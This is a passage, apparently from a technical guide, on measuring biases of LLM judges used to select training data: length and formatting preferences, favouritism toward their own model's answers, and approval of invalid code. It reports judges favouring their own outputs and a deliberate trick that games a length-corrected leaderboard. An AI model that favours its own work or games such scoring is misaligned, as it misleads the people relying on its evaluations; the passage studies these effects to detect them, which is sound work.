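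The best-known regression of this kind corrects a leaderboard. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Developers had found that longer answers raised their win rates. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x as

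σ( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / sd(Δ)) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ),

where σ is again the logistic function. The θ terms are the general strength of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and tanh flattens it so that very large differences add little. γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms allow for difficulty mattering more to one model than the other. After fitting this, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

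The correction removed much of the reward for padding. When the team told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate against its normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across models. With 38 models, that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the human voters may also have favored long answers.

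The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the bad answers were now short, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The doctored answers scored 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%. Something similar can happen by accident in a candidate pool. If, say, most of the very short candidates are broken in a way that the validity codes don't cover, the length loading will include the penalty for being broken.

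Adjustments like this have since become routine. *NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used a mixed-effects model to adjust its judges' scores to a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment changed the scores by less than 0.01 and left the ranking of systems unchanged.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used a mixed-effects model to describe judges rather than correct them. They took 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from SciArena, where researchers had voted for the better answer, and had four open-weight judges compare each pair in both orders. The model's features were the number of citations, how evenly the citations were spread over different sources, the age of the sources, the length of the answer, and how much of its content the other answer lacked. Each feature entered the model as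 the difference between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. All the variance inflation factors were below 2.

The regression's random effects included constants for the models that wrote the answers and for their combinations with question types. They also let the loadings vary by pair of models, subject and question type. The team started with the fullest version the data could support and dropped terms that didn't improve a standard measure of fit. Ranking the answering models by their estimated constants gave an order that had a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard, which suggests that the constants captured the models' general quality.

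Log-odds are hard to picture, so Hou and colleagues converted each loading into the average change in win rate when a feature's difference grows by one standard deviation:

| Judge | Spread over sources | Number of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

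All four judges gave more credit than the humans did for drawing on varied sources, and Skywork, the only one trained as a critic, marked answers down heavily for having more citations. Citation count was one of the few visible differences between Skywork's scoring and people's that a simple agreement rate would have obscured. On a second collection, with only 169 usable pairs, Skywork's citation penalty was no longer significant. The small sample may explain this, but loadings from one pool shouldn't be assumed to hold in another.

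Hou and colleagues stress that these are associations. To test whether judges respond to the citations themselves, they also altered the reference list, but not the text, of one randomly chosen answer in each pair of the smaller collection. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles cut every judge's preference for the altered answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Because the experimenters made the change themselves, hidden differences in quality can't explain the drop. A regression can suggest which features to test this way.

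### Testing whether two judges differ

Hou and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each judge. The 95% interval for citation count runs from −15.8 to −9.8 for Skywork and from −3.3 to −0.9 for Llama, so those two judges clearly differ. Less obvious differences need their own test, because a loading can be significant for one judge and not for another even when the two loadings are nearly the same size.

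The usual way is to put both judges' scores in one regression, give each item a separate constant for each judge, and add interactions, which are the feature columns multiplied by an indicator for the second judge. If both judges scored every candidate on the same scale, simply subtracting one score from the other gives identical results:

judge 2's score − judge 1's score = item constant + d₁ · (chose B) + d₂ · (invalid) + d₃ · log₂(length) + error.

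Here d₁ is the second judge's loading on B minus the first judge's. The constants absorb any difference in how strict the two judges are overall. The subtraction also cancels real differences in quality to the extent that both judges reward them equally. Better arguments for B are therefore unlikely to explain a large d₁ unless one judge is more sensitive to good arguments than the other. But a bias that the two judges share also cancels, so a d₁ of zero is not evidence that either judge is neutral.

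Estimating one average loading for a panel of judges can hide differences between them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the average effect of judging one's own output was close to zero partly because some judges favoured their own work and others marked it down. Differences between judges can also make the average less precise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), letting effects vary between the ten judges did not change the average estimates, but it widened the standard errors until none was significant. A pipeline usually selects with one judge, so that judge's own loadings are the ones to report.

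### When adjusting for length misleads

The analysis so far has held length fixed as a nuisance variable. This is right if length happens to differ between candidates for A and B. But if choosing B makes a justification longer, holding length fixed can mislead, because the extra length is part of the effect of choosing B.

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, for example, Jisun (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, that was associated with recognising what another person is going through. Jisun removed that direction while the model replied to 50 prompts, mostly from people seeking emotional support. For comparison, Jisun also removed five random directions, one at a time, on the same prompts. GPT-4o rated the replies for cognitive empathy (understanding the person's experience) and affective empathy (warmth), each from 1 to 7. A separate classifier,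 trained on human-labelled posts, rated cognitive empathy from 0 to 2.

Removing the empathy direction lowered GPT-4o's cognitive rating by 0.40 points. It also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66. Jisun regressed the scores on an indicator for the removal, then added length in words, then a constant for each prompt, clustering the errors by prompt:

| Columns in the regression | GPT-4o, cognitive | GPT-4o, affective | Classifier, cognitive |
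|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Removal and length | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Removal, length and prompt constants | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.19 |

GPT-4o's scores rose by about 0.0067 points per extra word. Over 34 words, that adds up to 0.23 points, the whole difference between 0.40 and 0.17. When the regression also included a constant for each prompt, the drop was 0.13, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.35 to a rise of 0.08.

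The intervention caused the replies to get shorter, so length here is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. If the model left out the sentences in which it would have shown that it understood the person, that omission made the replies both shorter and less empathetic, and adjusting for length removes part of the effect the study was looking for. The 0.40 is the total effect of the removal on GPT-4o's score. The 0.13 is an estimate of the direct effect, which is the effect that would remain if the replies had stayed the same length, so it doesn't show that the intervention did little to empathy. Dubois and colleagues were also aiming for a direct effect when they set their length term to zero.

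Direct effects are harder to estimate than total effects. Removing the direction almost always shortened the reply, so few replies lost the direction but kept their length, and the regression partly had to extrapolate. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, so length can't affect its score much, and its drop barely changed between the first row and the last. Jisun therefore rests the claim on the classifier, though a check that averaged the replies for each prompt was only borderline (p = 0.06). The classifier is also crude, and never chose the middle of its three levels on 617 test posts.

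The same issue arises with judge loadings whenever one option takes more words to defend. Speaking to the colleague first, for example, may need more explanation than telling the manager. Suppose that justifications for B are 1.5 times as long as those for A. With the loadings from the invented fit, the extra length adds 0.6 × log₂(1.5), or about 0.35 points. Candidates for B then score 1.15 points higher in total, 0.8 directly and 0.35 through length. The regression estimates the difference as 1.15 if length is left out and 0.8 if it is included.

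Holding length fixed can even bias the 0.8. Suppose thorough reasoning also takes words, and the regression has no column for thoroughness. Some of the words in a candidate for B go to the extra explanation, so if it is only as long as a candidate for A, it is probably less thorough. Comparing the two at equal length therefore makes b₁ too low.

The total gap of 1.15 points determines how far the training set will lean towards B, because selection acts on the whole score. The adjusted gap is more useful for deciding what to fix, because it estimates how much of the gap would remain if the generator were asked for justifications of equal length. Here, the judge would still score B 0.8 points higher.

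## Testing whether the judge rewards length and formatting

The invented fit in the previous section also gave 0.6 points per doubling of length, and a slope like that can have several causes. The judge may reward length itself. Longer justifications may contain more of what the instructions ask for. Or a better generator may write answers that are both longer and better. If a pool mixes a strong model that writes 200-word answers with a weak one that writes 80-word answers, length will predict the score even if it has no direct effect on it.

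Differences between generators are the easiest to control for. When several models wrote the pool, as in Olmo 3, the regression can include a constant for each model, so that each answer's length is measured relative to that model's average. A pool from one generator doesn't need this, though the same model may still write more when it has understood the dilemma better. It's harder to tell whether the judge is rewarding length itself or the content of longer answers. If longer justifications score higher because their arguments are better, a penalty on length will throw out good training data.

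### Length as a stand-in for information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward long answers for what is in them. They write the quality that a judge finds in answer z to instruction x as

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x).

D is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other qualities that don't depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. It is measured by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the answer is to a model that has read the instruction. Longer answers usually contain more information, so on this account length raises the score by raising H.

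In the main experiments, GPT-4 answered AlpacaEval's instructions under various prompts, then judged the results against its own ordinary answers. Some prompts changed desirability but kept entropy, the amount of information, about the same. Repeating an ordinary answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the result won fewer than half its comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also won fewer than half. Other prompts changed the amount of information. Concise answers won 16% of comparisons and detailed ones won 66%.

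These results fit the account but don't prove it. A prompt that asks for detail changes length and information together, so the second experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The pasted answers separate the two, but their repetition is so obvious that a judge could penalize it and still reward less obvious padding.

Hu and colleagues also had people judge the same comparisons. The table gives win rates in percent. The "quality enhancement" prompt called for relevant, logical and detailed answers.

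| Answers | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, corrected for length | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The win rate was about 50 points higher for detailed answers than for concise ones when GPT-4 was the judge, and about 51 points higher when people were. GPT-4 therefore rewarded the longer answers no more than people did, which suggests that these answers were more useful, unless people also have a bias toward length. The AlpacaEval length correction removed credit that people had also given, putting the "quality enhancement" answers slightly below the baseline although people preferred them two times out of three.

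The last two columns show an alternative to correcting afterwards. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five 200-word bands, up to 1,000 words, and each answer was compared only with the reference in its own band. In one case, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of around 600 words over a reference of around 200, while people chose the short one. When the reference was similar in length to the answer, GPT-4 and people made the same choice. Hu and colleagues concede that stretching or cutting an answer to fit a band can change its quality.

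GPT-4 was both judge and baseline, so some of these results may be specific to GPT-4. The basic ordering isn't specific to it, because ten commonly used reward models also scored detailed answers highest and concise answers lowest on average.

### Longer answers to medical questions

Ansari and colleagues measured the length slope in more recent judges. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions asked by practising US physicians. The same eight models then judged the answers. For each question, a judge received all eight answers at once, in random order and without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them from best to worst.

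When the same judge scored answers to the same question, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43) and had a rubric score, averaged over the five criteria, 0.59 points higher (0.53 to 0.64). That increase is a little under half of the 1.34-point gap between the best and worst models' average scores. The estimates account for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list, so they don't arise just because the strongest models write the most.

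It may still reflect content, because completeness is one of the five criteria, and including the sources and checkable details that count towards two others also makes an answer longer. Ansari and colleagues leave open whether the judges rewarded added detail, needless verbosity or both. Physicians had not finished a blinded review of the answers, so there was no independent measure of which were better.

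The slope was even steeper in simulated consultations. The same eight models played the doctor in 200 scenarios, with a Mistral model as the patient, and the judges ranked the eight conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places after two turns and between 2.7 and 3.0 places after four or more, out of a possible seven. This may be partly because a doctor who says more in a fixed number of turns can also ask more questions.

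The study mainly tested whether judges favour their own model's answers. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven judges. All eight judges ranked the same text, so the answer's quality can't explain a difference. Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the five criteria, the average was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. Naming the writers reduced the average only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a sample of 200.

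Length doesn't seem to explain why judges favour their own answers. For each doubling in the length of a model's answers, the favouritism was 0.54 places weaker on the medical questions but 0.24 to 0.33 places stronger on the consultations. Raw scores can hide this favouritism. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marks everything strictly.

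In a data pipeline, a judge's favouritism toward its own model's outputs matters mainly when the pool mixes generators. If that model wrote every candidate, they all get the same bonus, so it can't change which one wins.

### Longer answers to exam questions

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* seems at first to contradict the medical results. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. These six configurations then graded every answer three times. Unlike the medical judges, these judges usually had a marking scheme from the exam's publisher, with an official answer for 16 of the questions.

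For a given question, longer answers tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of the six judges. But Luna and Sonnet had almost the same average scores, 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks, with answers averaging about 230 and 520 characters. Luna had both the lowest and the highest average scores of any configuration, 0.790 and 0.934, though the length of its answers hardly changed between configurations. At high effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long.

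Both studies found that longer answers to the same question scored higher. The exam study differs in also comparing wordy writers with terse ones, a comparison that the medical regression removes by accounting for the writer. Suppose that a judge gives one mark for each relevant point and takes no account of length. A terse writer uses 60 words per point and a wordy one 138. Each writes two answers to the same question:

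| Writer | Points covered | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 3 | 180 | 3 |
| Terse | 6 | 360 | 6 |
| Wordy | 3 | 414 | 3 |
| Wordy | 6 | 828 | 6 |

A regression with a separate constant for each writer associates each doubling of length with 3 more marks, although length is not part of this judge's scoring. Within each writer's work, longer texts score higher because they cover more points. Length does not predict scores across the two writers because one uses more words per point, so both average 4.5 marks even though that writer produces 2.3 times as much text. The exam study gives the same explanation for its own results.

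That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison involves only two model families. If Sonnet's answers were somewhat worse, a bonus for length could have offset this, and no human graded the answers to rule this out. The two statistics also measure different things. A median rank correlation ignores the size of score differences and can hide a different pattern on a minority of questions, so longer answers could have scored slightly higher on most questions and much lower on a few.

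Marking schemes may also leave judges less room to reward length. The judges regraded answers to twelve of the questions with parts of the scheme removed. The intraclass correlation measures their agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed it, from 0.880 to 0.888. Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. The medical judges had criteria but no official answers, so they had to decide for themselves what a complete answer contains. Length may have more influence there, though neither study tested this directly. The workplace dilemmas have no official answers either.

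### When longer answers score lower

The sign of the slope can depend on the wording of the question. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of post-training. The model from each stage judged 200 pairs of very short stories by the other family, choosing which story was more creative and, separately, which was better.

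They mainly wanted to know whether training makes judges prefer predictable writing. They detected no such shift under "better", and put an upper bound of about 5 percentage points on it for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The effect of length changed more. These are the slopes with predictability held fixed, in probability of being picked per unit of log length:

| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
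|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | +0.005 | −0.069 |
| OLMo-2, final | +0.108 | −0.158 |
| Zephyr, base | +0.121 | +0.071 |
| Zephyr, final | +0.202 | +0.175 |

When the final OLMo-2 judge compared the same stories under two wordings, a story twice as long as its rival was about 11 percentage points less likely to be chosen as "better" but 7 or 8 points more likely to be chosen as "more creative". These figures assume that the logarithms are natural. Zephyr's judges favoured longer stories under either wording.

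Both columns warrant caution. The study used only ten story prompts and stopped generation at 220 tokens, so some of the longest stories break off mid-sentence. A judge that picks the shorter story as "better" may be choosing it because it has an ending. The "more creative" results are even less reliable. When the judges compared stories with scrambled copies of the same words, OLMo-2's trained judges picked the real story as more creative only 47% or 48% of the time, and one of Zephyr's did so 13% of the time. When the question was which story was "better", every judge picked the real one at least 88% of the time.

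Single-answer scores can fall with length too. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had six judges score answers to 50 questions, and needlessly wordy rewrites of those answers, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78 for the wordy versions, and most of the other judges also scored them slightly lower. Gao and colleagues think this happened because their rubric emphasised correctness and relevance.

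Their selection procedure makes the drop of 0.34 weak evidence that judges penalise length. They started with the answers that GPT-4o had scored highest, which left little room for a longer version to do better. They also kept a wordy version only if GPT-4o gave it at least a 9, and sent the others back for improvement. The same model then gave the versions they kept an average of 8.78, which shows how much such scores can move between runs or prompts. Even so, a strong preference for length would probably have raised the scores.

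### Padding and condensing

The direct way to test whether a judge rewards length is to change the number of words and keep the content the same. Repetition is the simplest method. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that appends repeated sentences to an answer, which makes the longer version strictly worse. A short script can do this in many languages, but repeated sentences are easy to spot, like the answers pasted three times.

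A language model can pad answers more subtly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a model to add relevant but redundant sentences. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses GPT-4o to make an answer about 50% longer by only restating points it already makes. The model pads only the worse answer in each pair, so a judge that rewards length will get some of its previously correct verdicts wrong.

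A model that pads an answer may also add or garble an argument, so someone has to read the results. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students checked a sample of 250 padded answers, with three students reading each answer, partly to see whether the padding had preserved the original factual claims.

The lengths of the test answers also need checking. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers without adding facts. The average length rose from 64 words to 178, but 16 of the rewrites were shorter than the originals. Soumik's original analysis identified the longer answer by its position instead of its measured length, which inflated the estimates. The corrected score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge with no length preference scores 0. Soumik also cut 25 long answers to about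 40% of their length and recorded how often each judge preferred the complete version.

| Judge | Leaning to longer answer, plain prompt | Same, with step-by-step reasoning | Chose complete over cut answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

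A judge that rewards length and a judge that rewards content would both choose the complete answer, so the last column can't distinguish between them. It does show that Claude's slight preference for shorter answers in the padding test wasn't a general preference for brevity.

With 50 pairs and few ties, the margin of error on a leaning is about ±0.27. Under the plain prompt, only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answer. In the 16 reversed pairs the longer answer was the original, so the score doesn't measure only padding. GPT-4o's leaning changed from −0.04 to +0.26 with step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that such reasoning can bring out a preference for length. It's therefore best to test a judge with the prompt the pipeline uses. These models are now old, so the method is probably more useful than the figures.

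Padding is a flawed test of length bias because the redundant text makes the answer worse. A judge might reward the extra words and penalize the redundancy equally, and so look neutral. Another test is to condense the answer to half its words while keeping every point. A judge that is indifferent to length should score the condensed answer the same or slightly higher. Cutting off the end of the answer doesn't work because it removes content. A general request for brevity can also remove content, as with the "concise" prompt that Hu and colleagues used, which asked for only the most crucial points. A reader can check that the condensed answer is complete by comparing it with a list of the points in the original.

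If rewriting is impractical, the judge can be tested on pairs that people rated as equally good. This is a weaker test because two equally good answers can still differ in content. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports such a test for spoken answers, in which every judge favoured the longer one. This preference for length hardly affected the ranking of models, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data. It could matter more in a candidate pool, where one model wrote every answer to the prompt and many are close in quality.

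### Pairs that differ only in formatting

Soumik also isolated the effect of markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and each judge compared the two versions in both orders. On the same scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If there were no ties, +0.76 would mean that the markdown version won 88% of the time. In a separate test with two identical answers, the order of the answers made almost no difference.

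The preference depended on the topic. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from only ten questions, but the pattern makes sense because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow.

To find out whether readers benefit too, Soumik and a volunteer each chose one version from each of 30 pairs, with the order randomised. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The two people agreed on only about half the pairs, so formatting may have mattered little to them, but two readers are too few to show what people generally prefer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the judges' preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49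 for Claude.

Whether a preference for length or formatting is an error depends on what the judge is meant to score. If the instructions ask for answers that are easy to read on a screen, lists deserve some credit. In the running example, the judge is supposed to score only the quality of the justification, so putting the same argument under headings should not raise the score.

### Testing the selecting judge

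For the workplace dilemmas, one could take 200 valid candidates from different items and have a model rewrite each one in four ways. The first version doubles the length without adding an argument, the second halves the length but keeps every argument, and the third puts the same text under headings and in lists. The fourth is a plain rewrite at the original length, which serves as a control because the model may polish the prose in any rewrite, whatever its instructions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes a prompt for this kind of plain rewrite, which changes only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow.

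The selecting judge then scores all the versions with its usual prompt. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of one point, the average difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.1. This error is small enough to compare the difference with the regression's loading of 0.6 points per doubling.

If the padded versions score 0.1 points above the controls and the condensed versions 0.1 below, only about 0.1 of the 0.6 loading is credit for length itself. The rest comes from content or something else that accompanies length in this pool. If the differences are 0.5 in each direction, most of the loading is credit for length itself, and the pipeline will favour longer justifications over shorter ones that make the same case. If both versions score below the controls, the judge may be penalising redundancy in the padded versions while the condensed versions have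 lost something, and someone should reread those texts before concluding anything about length.

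## Testing whether the judge penalises invalid answers

The invented fit took only half a point off an invalid candidate, so a long invalid answer could outscore a short valid one. Real judges can be as lenient. Most only read an answer, without running the program, parsing the output or checking the choice field against the permitted options, so an invalid answer that looks right can pass. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, analysed 50 cases in which a judge's score differed from the human annotators'. In 19 of them, the judge had failed to mark down code that looked fine but contained a subtle fault, such as a loop boundary off by one. Those completions were syntactically correct, so a parser would have accepted them too.

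A judge's rubric may also have no category for the defect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand. An LLM judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It wrote 125 such notes over 220 test conversations. By a keyword count, 114 described the agent mishandling the customer's confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice. No conversation failed the release check, which didn't use the judge's scores. This is one company's account of its own product, but it shows how a judge can describe a defect in its comments without the pipeline acting on it.

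A high score for an invalid answer can therefore mean that the judge missed the defect, or that it detected the defect but deducted little. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second. A student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x near the start of an exam answer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview labelled this a major error but gave credit for the later steps and awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Mao and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a large disagreement, but disputes about how heavily to penalise a mistake accounted for 26 of the 64 answers on which Gemini was at least two points off.

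Missed defects seem to be common as well. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in answers and read the judges' explanations when the score didn't change. Some explanations mentioned the error, but many did not. Those judges are old, but the difference between missing a defect and deducting too little for it still affects the remedy. A clearer instruction may fix a small deduction but won't help a judge that can't detect the defect.

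### Broken code with a high score

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and two versions of it trained further with GRPO. One version's rewards came from running its code against tests, and the other's came from a judge. The evaluation used 421 short Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP.

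The earlier study had saved 32 answers per question from each version. Fetanat used the released models to generate 128 new answers per question on different hardware. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, received the problem, a reference solution and the full answer, and output only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. An answer was invalid if it contained no code or if Python's parser rejected the code.

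| Version | Invalid, first run | Invalid, second run | Judge score, first run | Judge score, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% |
| Trained on tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% |
| Trained on a judge | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% |

The judge score is Pass@32, the estimated share of questions on which the judge approves at least one of 32 answers. Two thirds of the judge-trained model's answers had become unusable, but its score fell by only 2.73 points. The judge scored the two runs separately, so a change in the judging could account for part of that drop.

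Nearly all the invalid answers had a closing bracket that matched no opening one, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, in code that otherwise looked normal. Running out of tokens doesn't explain this, because it would leave brackets open. Fetanat couldn't establish the cause. The files may have been corrupt, or the software may have loaded them wrongly. Nothing suggests that the model had learned to fool a judge, and the version trained on tests failed in the same way.

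The judge approved the judge-trained model's valid answers more often than its invalid ones (83.35% versus 60.56%), but invalid answers were so common that they still made up 59.49% of everything it approved. A pipeline that trained on every approved answer would therefore have trained mostly on code that can't run.

A larger judge isn't necessarily stricter. Fetanat also had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge the same answers. It approved 81.6% of the valid answers, about as many as the larger judge, but only 30.4% of the invalid ones. With the smaller judge, the judge-trained model's Pass@32 was about 16 points lower than in the first run. Both judges come from the same family, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

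### Why many attempts hide the damage

The small fall in the score owes a lot to the number of attempts. These are the second-run results for the original model and the judge-trained one, in percent of questions with at least one success:

| Check | Original, 1 attempt | Judge-trained, 1 attempt | Original, 128 attempts | Judge-trained, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 84.12 | 68.10 | 97.15 | 96.44 |
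| Judge and parser | 83.92 | 27.59 | 97.15 | 66.51 |
| Tests | 33.74 | 11.42 | 44.18 | 28.27 |

With one attempt per question, the judge's scores for the two models differ by 16 points. With 128 attempts, the gap is 0.71 points, and its 95% interval includes zero. The gap shrinks because a question counts as a success if the judge approves any one of its answers. If the judge approves each answer independently with probability p, the chance of at least one approval in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. After four attempts, this is 99.9% for p = 0.84 and 99.0% for p = 0.68. Real scores rise more slowly because some questions are harder than others, but the gap shrinks for the same reason.

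Many of those successes depended on invalid code. When Fetanat also required the approved code to parse, the judge-trained model's success rate within 128 attempts fell from 96.44% to 66.51%, while the original model's didn't change. The test results are lower still, partly because the MBPP prompts leave out the function name that the tests call. Supplying the name raised the original model's success on MBPP from 12.45% to 79.38%. The low test scores are therefore a poor guide to how many answers the judge wrongly approved.

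Extra attempts don't help a training set the way they help this score, because only the answer that the pipeline keeps enters the training set. If the pipeline samples until the judge approves an answer, more candidates make an approval more likely but don't make the approved answer more likely to be valid. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limits accuracy at any computing budget, and point out that developers use the same kind of sampling to build training data. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics, where the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted however many attempts the model had. False positives were also more frequent on harder benchmarks.

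### The same error rate in two pools

Suppose a judge approves 80% of valid candidates and 10% of invalid ones. Here is what it does with 1,000 candidates from a healthy generator and 1,000 from a broken one:

| | 1% invalid | 60% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid candidates approved | 792 of 990 | 320 of 400 |
| Invalid candidates approved | 1 of 10 | 60 of 600 |
| Invalid share of approvals | 0.1% | 15.8% |

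The judge is equally good in both columns. In general, if π is the invalid share of the pool, f the approval rate for invalid candidates and v the approval rate for valid ones,

invalid share of approvals = πf / (πf + (1 − π)v).

Fetanat's results fit this pattern. The judge approved 47.69% of the original model's invalid answers, a high error rate, but only 216 of the model's 53,888 answers were invalid, so they made up 0.23% of its approvals. If the judge had approved the judge-trained model's invalid answers at the same rate, they would have made up about 54% of its approvals for that model, close to the actual 59.49%. Almost all the harm therefore came from the larger number of invalid answers. A judge that selects good training data from one set of candidates can fill a later training set with invalid answers even if its error rate stays the same.

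One can also run the calculation backwards and estimate how much of a pool is valid from the judge's approval rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in this notation is

valid share = (approval rate − f) / (v − f).

In the second column above, the judge approves 38% of the pool, and the formula gives (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 40%, the correct share of valid answers. But f and v must be accurate for the pool being estimated. With the rates from the original model's answers, the formula estimates that 56% of the judge-trained model's answers were valid, while the parser found 33%. Running a program is simpler for anything a program can check, so the formula is worth using only for requirements that need a reader.

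### Planting defects

Like the length loading, the invalidity loading can reflect other differences between candidates, since a candidate that lacks the choice field may also contain worse reasoning. One can isolate the judge's response to the defect by scoring a good candidate with and without the defect added.

Fetanat tested this by adding one surplus bracket to 13,404 of the original model's answers. The judge's approval rate fell from 84.1% to 60.2%, so it still approved most of the broken code. Even with a defect in every answer, Pass@32 was 91.92% according to the judge and zero according to the parser and the tests. The judge returned only a 1 or a 0, so these results can't show whether it missed the bracket or treated it as a typo.

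Testing the judge on intact answers matters as much as testing it on broken ones, because a judge that objects to everything would catch every defect. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a language model found nearly all the structural faults planted in small argument diagrams, including missing fields, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) accounts for false alarms by subtracting their rate on matched correct answers from the rate at which the judge catches defects.

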